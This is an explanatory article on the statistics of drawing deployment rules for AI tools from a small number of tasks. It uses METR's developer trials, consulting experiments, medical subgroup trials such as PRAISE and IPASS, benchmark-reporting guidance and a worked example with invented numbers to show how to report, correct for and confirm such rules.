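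Another result looks more like a deployment rule, because developers can predict how much time AI will save before they start work. AI did not slow developers down on tasks where they predicted it would save at least a third of their time, and the slowdown shrank steadily across three groups of tasks as the predicted saving rose. But three groups would fall into that order by chance one time in six, so the pattern needs testing on new tasks.

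Practice with Cursor did not clearly reduce the slowdown over the first 50 hours of use. Beyond 50 hours, the estimate was a speedup of roughly 25%, but only one developer had that much experience.

After publication, a second developer corrected their reported experience, telling the researchers they had used Cursor for more than 100 hours before the trial. AI had slowed this developer down, and adding their tasks to the group moved the estimate to about zero. Becker and colleagues kept the original figure for consistency and explained the correction in a footnote.

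Even without the correction, the first developer's result could not support a rule about practice. A quarter of the 16 developers were not slowed down, so picking one at random would turn up such an exception about one time in four.

Research on other groups could easily lead to opposing rules about experience. Becker and colleagues cite several studies in which less experienced workers gained most from AI. However, *How much does AI impact development speed?* (Paradis, Grey and colleagues, 2024), a trial of 96 Google engineers, found that those who coded for more hours a day were faster with AI. It estimated that AI cut the time for a complex task by about 21%, with a wide confidence interval. Years in a job, knowledge of a project, daily hours of coding and practice with a tool are different features, and a trial of one provides little evidence about the others.

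### What the 2026 follow-up changed

In August 2025, METR began a second trial with newer AI tools. It produced data on more than 800 tasks from 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first trial.

| Developers | Change in time with AI | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

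The trial gives no good reason to advise returning and new developers differently, although the last two rows show a larger estimated benefit from AI for the returning developers. On the logarithmic scale, the estimates are −0.198 for returning developers and −0.041 for new ones, with standard errors of about 0.144 and 0.063. The difference is −0.158 with a standard error of 0.157, so the p-value is 0.32.

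The change over time looks more convincing, even though the speedup in the second trial is not significant by itself. The difference between the first and second rows is −0.372, with a standard error of 0.164 and a p-value of 0.02 if we treat the estimates as independent.

But the interaction test can't correct for changes in who took part and what they worked on. Six of the original developers are missing from the second row, and METR reports that more developers were refusing to do half their work without AI. It had also cut pay from $150 an hour to $50. Among those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk doing them without AI. METR randomised tasks only after developers had submitted them, so randomisation couldn't make up for the ones they withheld.

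Some developers also failed to finish tasks on which METR had forbidden AI, and one finished none of them. Others ran several AI agents at once or did unrelated work while they waited, which made their time hard to measure.

METR thinks the withheld tasks and missing developers probably make AI look less helpful than it was. These omissions could also distort subgroup comparisons. If developers who rely heavily on AI withhold the tasks where it helps most, they may appear to gain less from it than sceptics who submit all their tasks.

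METR believes AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than in early 2025, but considers its data very weak evidence of how much more. The original result still describes 16 people using early-2025 tools. It does not justify a general rule that experienced developers should avoid AI on projects they know well, because the tools have changed and METR can no longer reliably measure their effect in the same way.

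The organisation is considering shorter, more intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay, and experiments with fixed tasks. It could also randomise developers instead of tasks, so that each person uses AI for everything or nothing. That would stop people from withholding particular tasks, but it would reduce statistical power and make recruitment harder.

Surveys avoid the problem of forbidding AI use but depend on people's own judgement. Respondents to a survey published in May thought AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026 (METR, 2026). METR doubts that the gains are so large. Its own staff gave the lowest estimates of any subgroup, possibly because they knew about the gap between perceived and measured speed in the first trial.

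### 758 consultants and one hard task

A well-known 2023 experiment had many more participants than METR's trials but far too few kinds of task. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave 758 management consultants realistic work to do with or without GPT-4, then a leading model. They published the results as a working paper, *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*. A peer-reviewed journal published the study in March 2026, according to Harvard Business School's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026).

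The "frontier" is the boundary of what AI can do well, and it is jagged because tasks that look equally hard to people can fall on opposite sides of it. On 18 tasks the researchers placed inside the frontier, consultants with AI worked faster and produced better results. On one task they placed outside it, 84% of consultants without AI got the right answer, compared with 60% to 70% of those using it.

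The study had hundreds of participants, so there is little doubt that AI made consultants worse at that task. But the sample size for a claim about tasks outside the frontier is one, and more consultants wouldn't change that. The 18 successful tasks all belonged to one exercise about developing a new shoe, so the comparison is closer to one exercise against another than to 18 tasks against one.

The researchers also built the difficult task around a known blind spot, where they expected the model to give a wrong but convincing answer, because they had trouble finding a task that consultants would do better without AI. This was a sensible way to test whether skilled people notice such errors, but it can't show how common such tasks are in ordinary consulting or what feature would identify one in advance.

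The experiment therefore supports the advice to check an AI's answer independently when a mistake would be serious, even if the answer looks good and the user is an expert. It doesn't support a rule for sorting tasks, such as "use AI only inside the frontier". That rule has no criterion a consultant could measure, and newer models may well succeed at the task GPT-4 failed.

In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone covered more kinds of task than earlier work, pooling 106 experiments. They compared people working with AI against whichever did better alone, the people or the AI, and found that the combination did worse on average. The losses were mainly in tasks that required a decision, while tasks that involved creating something tended to show gains.

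That is a better basis for advice about kinds of task, although far fewer of the results came from creative work. The studies also differed in other ways, such as how good the AI was compared with the people, so the kind of task may not have caused the difference. The result doesn't contradict the consultants' gains, because Dell'Acqua and colleagues only compared people using AI with people working alone.

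### Amlodipine in heart failure

Medical researchers have sometimes tested a subgroup claim in a new trial large enough to settle it. One of the best-known cases involves amlodipine, a blood-pressure drug that doctors hoped would help patients whose hearts pump too weakly.

The first trial, PRAISE-1, found no significant overall benefit. The hazard ratio for death or hospital admission for heart problems was 0.91 (p = 0.31). A hazard ratio compares the rates at which events happen in two groups, and 1 means no difference.

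Packer, Schiattarella and colleagues (2026) recount in *Does Characterization of Phenotypic Heterogeneity Provide Mechanistic Insights* that amlodipine appeared to cut the risk of death by 46% (p < 0.001) in the subgroup of patients whose heart failure did not come from coronary disease, but not in the others. The interaction test for this difference gave a p-value of 0.004.

This subgroup claim had much better evidence than most. The researchers had named the subgroup in advance and had randomised patients with and without coronary disease separately, which kept the treatment groups balanced within each. Amlodipine might also relieve spasms in the small vessels of the heart, which offered a biological explanation.

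PRAISE-2 then tested amlodipine in patients without coronary disease, with the same protocol, dose and investigators. The hazard ratio for death was 1.09 (95% interval 0.92 to 1.29), so even the favourable end of the interval is only an 8% reduction.

Pooling the two results for these patients gives a hazard ratio of about 0.96, with an interval from about 0.83 to 1.12, assuming the first trial's p-value was just below 0.001. This estimate is biased in the drug's favour, because the first result attracted attention for being so large.

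A p-value of 0.004 can mislead this badly because it doesn't account for how rarely subgroup differences are real. Suppose that 5 in every 100 that researchers test are real, and that trials have the 29% power calculated above. At a cutoff of 0.004, the 95 false differences would produce 0.38 significant results on average, and the 5 real ones 0.35. About half of these significant results would be false, even if nobody had searched for them.

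Acting on the claim would have put patients at risk. *Cardiovascular adverse effects of common non-oncologic medications* reports that patients on amlodipine had high rates of swelling and fluid in the lungs in both trials.

*Impact of amlodipine on clinical outcomes for heart failure*, a Korean study of insurance records, has since linked the drug to fewer deaths in patients with enlarged, weakened hearts. But doctors chose who got amlodipine and may have given it to patients who were already likely to live longer, so the study can't outweigh a randomised trial designed to answer the same question.

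Packer and colleagues describe three more trials, in patients whose hearts pump normally but still can't meet the body's needs. None showed an overall benefit, but in each, the treatment's effect differed significantly between subgroups that the researchers had named in advance.

| Trial and drug | Patients who seemed to benefit | Interaction p-value | Later trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| PEP-CHF, perindopril | Those with a previous heart attack | 0.034 | Not confirmed with drugs that act on the same hormone system |
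| INDIE-HFpEF, inorganic nitrite | Those with high levels of a blood marker of heart strain; those with an irregular heartbeat | 0.04; 0.02 | Not seen with other nitrites and nitrates |
| CAPACITY-HFpEF, praliciguat | Younger patients; women | 0.004; 0.04 | Not confirmed with vericiguat, a similar drug |

These are weaker tests than PRAISE-2 because most of the later trials tested a related drug instead of the same one. Packer and colleagues chose the examples to support their argument against sorting heart-failure patients into types, so the table can't show how often subgroup claims fail.

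### How often subgroup claims survive

In a 2017 audit, Joshua Wallach and colleagues examined 64 trials whose abstracts made 117 subgroup claims. Only 46 of the claims had a significant interaction test behind them. The trial researchers had specified 13 of those 46 in advance and had corrected one for multiple testing. Wallach and colleagues found that later studies had tried to corroborate only five of the 46, and none of the five was corroborated.

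All five retested claims failed, but five is a small sample. The 95% Wilson interval for the share of claims that would survive a retest runs from 0 to 43%, and the claims researchers chose to retest may not be typical. The other 41 claims were not retested and could be true or false.

*Subgroup Analysis in Pulmonary Hypertension-Specific Therapy Clinical Trials* also found missing interaction tests, in trials of drugs for high blood pressure in the lungs. It identified 13 subgroup claims in 11 trials, only three of which reported an interaction test. Five of the 11 trials had failed to show an effect on their main outcome, which is when researchers have most reason to look for a subgroup that benefited. Most aspects of the analyses improved between 2000 and 2019.

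An interaction test is not enough if researchers choose the subgroups after seeing the results. ISIS-2, a 1988 trial of aspirin in about 17,000 patients with suspected heart attacks, illustrated this by sorting patients by star sign. Aspirin appeared to increase deaths by 9% among those born under Gemini or Libra and to reduce them by 28% among everyone else. An interaction test that treats these as two ordinary subgroups gives a p-value below 0.01. But there are 66 ways to pick two star signs out of 12, so a search will often produce a result like this by chance. *An approach to addressing subpopulation considerations in systematic reviews* advises reviewers that no significance test is reliable for subgroups chosen in this way.

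### When ignoring a difference does harm

Ignoring every subgroup finding would also be dangerous. Gefitinib is a lung cancer drug that blocks EGFR, a protein that drives tumour growth in patients with certain mutations. The IPASS trial, published in 2009, compared it with chemotherapy. The hazard ratio for progression or death with gefitinib was 0.48 in patients with an EGFR mutation and 2.85 in patients whose tumours tested negative.

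Averaged over all patients, gefitinib looked better than chemotherapy. A doctor who relied on that average would have given gefitinib to patients without the mutation, whose disease progressed at nearly three times the rate on it as on chemotherapy. Later trials that enrolled only patients with the mutation, including a Japanese trial published in 2010, confirmed that gefitinib delayed progression in these patients.

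The two subgroup effects in IPASS are about eight standard errors apart on the log scale, compared with about three in PRAISE-1. The gefitinib finding also had more support beforehand. *Characteristics and interpretation of subgroup analyses based on tumour characteristics*, the plan for a survey of cancer trials, includes among its criteria for judging subgroup claims whether the researchers correctly predicted the direction of the difference and whether earlier evidence supported it. Laboratory work and data from earlier patients had already linked EGFR mutations to a response to gefitinib. For amlodipine, the explanation about small vessels seems to have come after the result.

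Packer and colleagues would trust a subgroup finding only if the trial also showed an overall effect and later trials repeated the finding. Requiring replication is sound, but requiring an overall effect is too strict for some deployment rules. If a tool helps on half of all tasks and hurts equally on the other half, its average effect is zero, yet a correct rule for when to use it would be most useful in that case. The lack of an overall effect is a good reason to suspect that someone went looking for a subgroup, but it doesn't show that the effect is the same in every subgroup.

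Doctors sometimes have to act on a finding before anyone can repeat it. Diltiazem, another heart drug, showed no clear overall benefit in a trial of 2,466 patients who had recently had a heart attack. *Cardiovascular adverse effects of common non-oncologic medications* reports that diltiazem increased heart problems among the 490 with fluid in their lungs (hazard ratio 1.41, interval 1.01 to 1.96). In patients without fluid, the hazard ratio was 0.77. An interaction test gives a p-value of about 0.004, the same as in PRAISE-1.

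The two findings still justify different decisions. Diltiazem weakens the heart's contractions, so doctors had a reason to expect harm in patients whose hearts were already failing. Those patients lose little by avoiding the drug if the finding is false, since the trial gave no clear evidence that it helped patients overall, but ignoring a true finding exposes them to more heart attacks and deaths. With amlodipine, acting on a false finding meant giving patients a useless drug with side effects, so it made sense to wait for PRAISE-2.

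## How to report a rule drawn from a few tasks

Researchers could test the amlodipine claim properly because the first trial had reported which patients seemed to benefit, how they were compared, and that the subgroup had been specified in advance. Deployment rules for AI systems usually come with much less information.

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) started with 46,114 papers from six leading AI conferences, and 29 experts reviewed the 445 that introduced a new benchmark for language models. Only 16.0% of those papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and 17.1% chose at least some of their questions at random from a defined set. A confidence interval meant to apply to new questions assumes that the tested questions were chosen at random.

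These percentages are approximate, because pairs of reviewers who read the same 46 papers agreed only moderately. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review. It ends in 2024, so it can't show whether reporting has since improved.

### What to include

| What to report | Why |
|---|---|
| The number of tasks, next to the number of runs | A claim about new tasks depends mainly on the number of tasks |
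| Every task's result, with and without the tool | Readers can spot unusual tasks and try other analyses |
| An interval for the effect and another for the threshold | A study can measure a gain fairly well and still not locate the cutoff |
| How many features, cutoffs and subgroups the team tried, including the ones it dropped | Nobody can correct for a search of unknown size |
| Which analyses the team planned before seeing results | An ordinary p-value is valid only for an analysis that didn't depend on the results |
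| The result with each task left out in turn | One task can create a pattern |
| The smallest effect the study could reliably detect | Without it, "no difference" may only mean "too few tasks" |
| The kinds of task, model and set-up the rule does not cover | An interval allows for sampling error, not for a change of subject |

Several of these items come from Miller, who recommends printing the number of questions beside each score's standard error and, where questions come in groups, the number of groups. For comparisons, he recommends reporting the average difference on the same questions, with its interval. In his invented example, one model loses to another by 3.1 points on a benchmark of 164 questions and by 2.7 points on a second benchmark, then wins by 2.5 points on a third, which has 5,000 questions. Only the win is distinguishable from zero, even though the model looks worse for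 losing on two of the three benchmarks.

Miller also gives a formula for the smallest difference a study can reliably detect. Under his assumptions about noise, a study with 198 questions can detect a difference of 13.2 points if it asks each question once, or 7.5 points if it asks each one ten times.

The free software library *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) takes a table of results for each question and returns the difference, an interval, a p-value and the number of questions. Chandrahas used it to reanalyse the scores of nine models on MMLU, a general-knowledge test with 14,042 questions. Three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not significant after correction for all 36 possible comparisons. Comparing the models question by question would probably have been more sensitive, but he had only the overall scores, which is a good reason to publish every task's result.

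The software can correct only for the comparisons a team enters, so the report still has to list the rest.

### What official guidance covers

NIST, the US standards agency, published a report on statistical models for AI testing in February 2026. Its summary, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the questions tested, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on similar new questions. NIST asks evaluators to state which one they are estimating and what they assume.

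The report recommends considering mixed models, which separate variation between questions from variation between runs. In NIST's tests, a group of models averaged about 83% on both a set of questions about tables and a set about logical fallacies. On the table questions, the models were more consistent across runs of the same question, but their success varied more from question to question. A team with results like these would gain relatively little from more runs of each question.

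NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced a broader draft in January 2026, with a section on analysing and reporting results. In July, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a network of government bodies from nine countries and the European Union, issued its own guide, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). It tells evaluators to state what they are measuring and what they leave out, to use power analysis to judge whether a benchmark has enough questions, and to record every change they make while refining a procedure and how that change affects the results.

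The network's guide does not cover interpreting results, the step that matters most here, since a deployment rule is an interpretation. It also excludes tests of AI agents, although it says many of its practices apply to them.

### A report on twelve tasks

Suppose a team wants to know when to add a reviewer, a second agent that checks the first agent's work. The team picks 12 office tasks and counts the steps in a standard solution to each. It then runs each task 200 times without the reviewer and 200 times with it. The numbers in this example are invented.

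| Task | Steps | Success without reviewer | Success with reviewer | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 72% | 66% | −6 |
| 2 | 5 | 60% | 64% | +4 |
| 3 | 7 | 80% | 70% | −10 |
| 4 | 8 | 56% | 58% | +2 |
| 5 | 10 | 68% | 60% | −8 |
| 6 | 11 | 48% | 54% | +6 |
| 7 | 14 | 62% | 78% | +16 |
| 8 | 15 | 44% | 46% | +2 |
| 9 | 18 | 50% | 74% | +24 |
| 10 | 20 | 38% | 34% | −4 |
| 11 | 24 | 34% | 52% | +18 |
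| 12 | 30 | 40% | 56% | +16 |

The team had planned to test only the average gain. After seeing the results, it also split the tasks into two halves by each of four features: steps, files, length of instructions and number of applications. The split by steps gave the largest difference, and the team could write this conclusion:

> In 4,800 runs, a reviewer raised success by 12 points on tasks with more than 12 steps and lowered it by 2 points on shorter tasks (p < 0.000001). Developers should add a reviewer to tasks with more than 12 steps.

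Every number in it follows from the data, but the p-value is calculated as if the 4,800 runs were independent evidence about office tasks, and the conclusion omits the other three features. An honest report needs the following calculations.

1. **Average gain.** The 12 gains average 5 points, with a standard deviation of 11.2. The standard error is 11.2/√12 = 3.2, and with 12 tasks the 95% interval extends 2.20 standard errors either side, from −2 to 12. For up to 12 tasks, evalci can also calculate an exact p-value by trying every combination of plus and minus signs on the gains. Of the 4,096 combinations, 678 give an average at least 5 points from zero, so p = 0.17.
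2. **Difference between long and short tasks.** The averages are +12 and −2, a difference of 14. The variance within the two halves is 80, so the standard error is √(80/6 + 80/6) = 5.2 and the interval runs from 2 to 26. Of the 924 ways to divide the gains into two groups of six, 26 give a difference at least this large in either direction, so p = 0.028.
3. **Correction for the search.** Multiplying by the four features gives p = 0.11. The interval widens to between −2 and 30.
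4. **Threshold.** The line that best fits the gains is −7.2 + 0.88 × steps, which crosses zero at 8 steps. Fieller's interval for that point has an upper end of 15 steps and a lower end below zero, so the data allow a threshold below every task in the study.
5. **Leaving out one task.** The difference between long and short tasks stays between 12 and 17 points whichever task the team leaves out. The crossing point stays between 6 and 10 steps.
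6. **Smallest detectable difference.** With this much variation between tasks, the study had 80% power only for a difference of about 16 points, or about 21 after correction for four features.

Miller's formula is designed for large samples, so it would give 14 points in the last step instead of 16. The bootstrap interval that evalci reports has a similar weakness, and would extend about 6 points either side of the average gain instead of 7.

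The team could then write:

> We tested a reviewer on 12 office tasks, running each task 200 times with it and 200 times without. Our planned analysis found an average gain of 5 points (95% interval −2 to 12). We then compared longer and shorter tasks, one of four such comparisons that we chose after seeing the results. The gain was 14 points higher on tasks with more than 12 steps (interval −2 to 30 and p = 0.11, both corrected for four comparisons). No single task accounts for this difference, but the study could reliably detect only differences of about 21 points or more. Our best estimate is that the gain reaches zero at 8 steps, but the data are compatible with any cutoff up to 15 steps, or with none, so we can't give one. The longer tasks were also harder, so difficulty may matter instead of length. We tested one model and one reviewer, on tasks of 4 to 30 steps from one office. The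 table gives results for every task.

This version is longer and less exciting, but another team can test it. It also corrects the cutoff. The team had split the tasks at 12 steps because that was the middle of its sample, but that midpoint has no particular connection with the point where a reviewer stops helping.

*The Metacognitive Probe* (2026), which tests how well language models' confidence matches their performance, is an example of plain reporting with only eight units. It compared its ranking of eight models with their ranking on MMLU and found a correlation of 0.643. That number could look impressive on its own, but the paper also gives the interval, −0.11 to 0.93, and makes no claim that its overall score agrees with outside tests.

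### Judging the claim with ICEMAN

Medical researchers have a standard questionnaire for judging subgroup claims, the Instrument to assess the Credibility of Effect Modification Analyses (ICEMAN), which Stefan Schandelmaier and colleagues published in 2020. The five main questions in its version for randomised trials also work for judging a deployment rule.

| ICEMAN's question, in brief | The rule about 12 steps |
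|---|---|
| Did the researchers correctly predict the direction of the difference? | No, they noticed it in the results |
| Does earlier evidence support it? | The team knows of none |
| Does an interaction test make chance an unlikely explanation? | No, p = 0.028 before correction |
| Did they test few features, or allow for the number? | They tested four, and only the honest version allows for that |
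| If the feature is a continuous scale, did they avoid an arbitrary cutoff? | The split at 12 is arbitrary, but the fitted line uses the whole scale |

The reader gives each answer on a four-point scale and then rates the claim's overall credibility. This rule would rate low.

ICEMAN treats chance as an unlikely explanation only if the interaction p-value is 0.005 or less. The amlodipine claim met that standard, but the second trial did not confirm it. A good answer to one ICEMAN question therefore can't make up for poor answers to the others.

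The questionnaire was designed for trials in which each patient normally counts once, so its main questions don't cover whether the researchers counted the right units, which is a gap when it is applied to AI tests. The overstated report's p-value of less than one in a million would get the best possible answer to the third question. Readers of AI studies need to check the number of tasks before they use the rest of the questionnaire.

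### Acting before the evidence is good

The team may have to decide about the reviewer before it can run a better study. Waiting makes sense if the current system works acceptably and a mistake would be hard to undo. Often the team can make the choice reversible instead, for example by adding the reviewer for one department for three months, with a setting to switch it off.

A staged trial also produces evidence. The team assigns the reviewer at random to some of the long tasks from its ordinary work, and expands its use only if the results justify it. But the team can usually attempt each task only once, with or without the reviewer, so the comparison is noisy. Detecting a 12-point gain with 80% power would take about 540 tasks, and detecting a 6-point gain would take about four times as many.

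The team also needs a threshold that reflects costs. Suppose the reviewer costs $0.40 per task and a success is worth $10. The reviewer then has to raise the success rate by 4 points to pay for itself, and the fitted line reaches that gain at about 13 steps instead of 8. A company that values a success at $40 needs a gain of only 1 point, which the line reaches at about 9 steps. Because companies can draw different thresholds from the same data, the estimated gains are more useful to them than another company's cutoff.

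The confidence needed to act on a rule depends on how much a wrong decision loses compared with what a correct one gains. If a correct decision to act gains B and a wrong one loses H, acting has a positive expected value when the probability of being right is above H/(B + H). This threshold is 50% when the gain and loss are equal, and 95% when the loss is 19 times the gain.

Even the cost-based threshold of 13 steps is very uncertain, with an interval that runs from below the shortest task to 24 steps. A wide band suits this evidence better than a sharp cutoff. The team could use the reviewer on tasks above 24 steps, leave it out below 8, where the line predicts no gain, and assign it at random in between. The upper edge rests on little data, since only one task had more than 24 steps. The interval doesn't rule out a worthwhile gain on short tasks, so leaving the reviewer out below 8 steps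 is a choice to favour the cheaper option.

Random assignment within the band costs little if the fitted line is roughly right. At 11 steps, the line predicts a gain of 2.5 points, 1.5 points below the reviewer's break-even gain. Using the reviewer there by mistake would lose about $0.15 per task.

"Not yet clear" should also be an acceptable result, as it was in Huang's replay of completed benchmarks. Huang recommends using the costs and risks of the decision to choose the smallest worthwhile improvement beforehand, and separately limiting how many comparisons may remain unresolved. Someone sorting a leaderboard can accept many unresolved pairs and run the full benchmark on them, but a buyer needs most pairs resolved.

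### The objection that one must choose anyway

The economist Karl Claxton argued in *The irrelevance of inference* (1999) that significance tests are the wrong basis for decisions about medical treatments. A health service has to choose a treatment, and keeping the old one because the new one missed p < 0.05 is also a choice. It should choose the treatment with the higher expected net benefit, and consider uncertainty separately when deciding whether to pay for more research.

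Suppose earlier studies suggest that true average gains for a group of tasks centre on zero, with a standard deviation of 5 points. Partial pooling then shrinks the reviewer's estimated gain on long tasks from 12 points to 7.8. That gain is worth $0.78 per task and the reviewer costs $0.40, so the expected profit is $0.38 per task. On short tasks, the estimated gain is −1.3 points, so the reviewer loses money. For now, the best choice is to use the reviewer only on long tasks, even though the corrected p-value is 0.11.

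The team can use the same reasoning to decide whether more testing is worthwhile. On these assumptions, there is about a 10% chance that the gain on long tasks is below the 4 points needed to justify the reviewer. Knowing the true gain would let the team avoid using the reviewer in that case, which is worth about 1.3 cents per long task on average. Over 10,000 long tasks, perfect knowledge would be worth about $135, so a $6,600 study would not pay for itself. Over a million, perfect knowledge would be worth about $13,500, so a good study might.

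The objection therefore justifies acting on a non-significant result, but not using the raw estimate. With the full 12 points, the expected profit would be $0.80 per task, more than twice as much, because that figure ignores how small studies exaggerate effects. Even 7.8 points is probably too high, because the calculation includes only one of the four features the team tried.

The answer also depends on the assumed spread of true gains. If their standard deviation were 2 points instead of 5, the estimate for long tasks would shrink to 2.8 points and the reviewer would lose money there too. A team that justifies its choice by expected value should publish these assumptions so that readers who disagree can redo the calculation.

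The need to choose also doesn't justify describing the rule as established. "We use a reviewer on long tasks for now" reports a decision, while "Reviewers help on long tasks" is a claim about the world that other people will build on, with different costs and without knowing about the other three features.

### Confirming the rule

Before running a confirmation study, the team writes down the exact rule, such as "add this reviewer to tasks with more than 12 steps", and specifies how to count steps, which model and prompts to use, and how to treat crashed runs. It could choose a different cutoff at this stage, such as 13, but if it changes the cutoff after seeing new results, the study is no longer a confirmation.

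The new tasks should come from a procedure that others could repeat. The team could list every task that arrives in a given month, remove unsuitable ones using written criteria, count the steps in the rest, and draw the required number of long and short tasks with a recorded random seed. Yang and Shi did something similar for two of their three customer-service domains, drawing 50 tasks from each with one seeded shuffle. They first checked their set-up by reproducing a published result, and got 80.7% compared with 82.5% on the public leaderboard.

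It helps if the people who tune the system can't see the new tasks. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program*, NIST began a programme in July 2026 that tests models on hidden data so that developers can't train on it. A small team can get some of the same protection by asking a colleague to choose the tasks and keep them hidden.

The team must also decide in advance what would count as failure. With a 4-point gain as the break-even point, it could use these criteria:

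- The rule passes if the 95% interval for the gain is entirely above 4 points on long tasks and entirely below 4 on short ones.
- It fails if the interval is entirely below 4 on long tasks or entirely above 4 on short ones.
- Any other result leaves the rule unresolved.

The criteria use intervals so that a study that is too small leaves the rule unresolved instead of counting against it. If the true gains are 7.8 and −1.3 points, Miller's formula gives 7.85 × 80/(7.8 − 4)² = 43 long tasks and 7.85 × 80/(−1.3 − 4)² = 23 short tasks. At $100 per task, these 66 tasks would cost the $6,600 assumed above. Each half of the rule would then have an 80% chance of passing, but both would pass only about 64% of the time, so a cautious team would use more tasks.

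Researchers also have to accept a failed test. *The Metacognitive Probe* had specified that people with more education should score higher, with a rank correlation of at least 0.30. Among 69 people, the correlation was −0.07, with an interval from −0.24 to 0.10. The paper reports this as a failed test and drops its idea that the scores reflect stages of development.

An unresolved result is more tempting to adjust, because a few more tasks might push the interval past 4 points. The team can add tasks only if it set a stopping rule beforehand that accounts for repeated looks at the data. Otherwise, it should report the deployment rule as unresolved and start a new study with new tasks.
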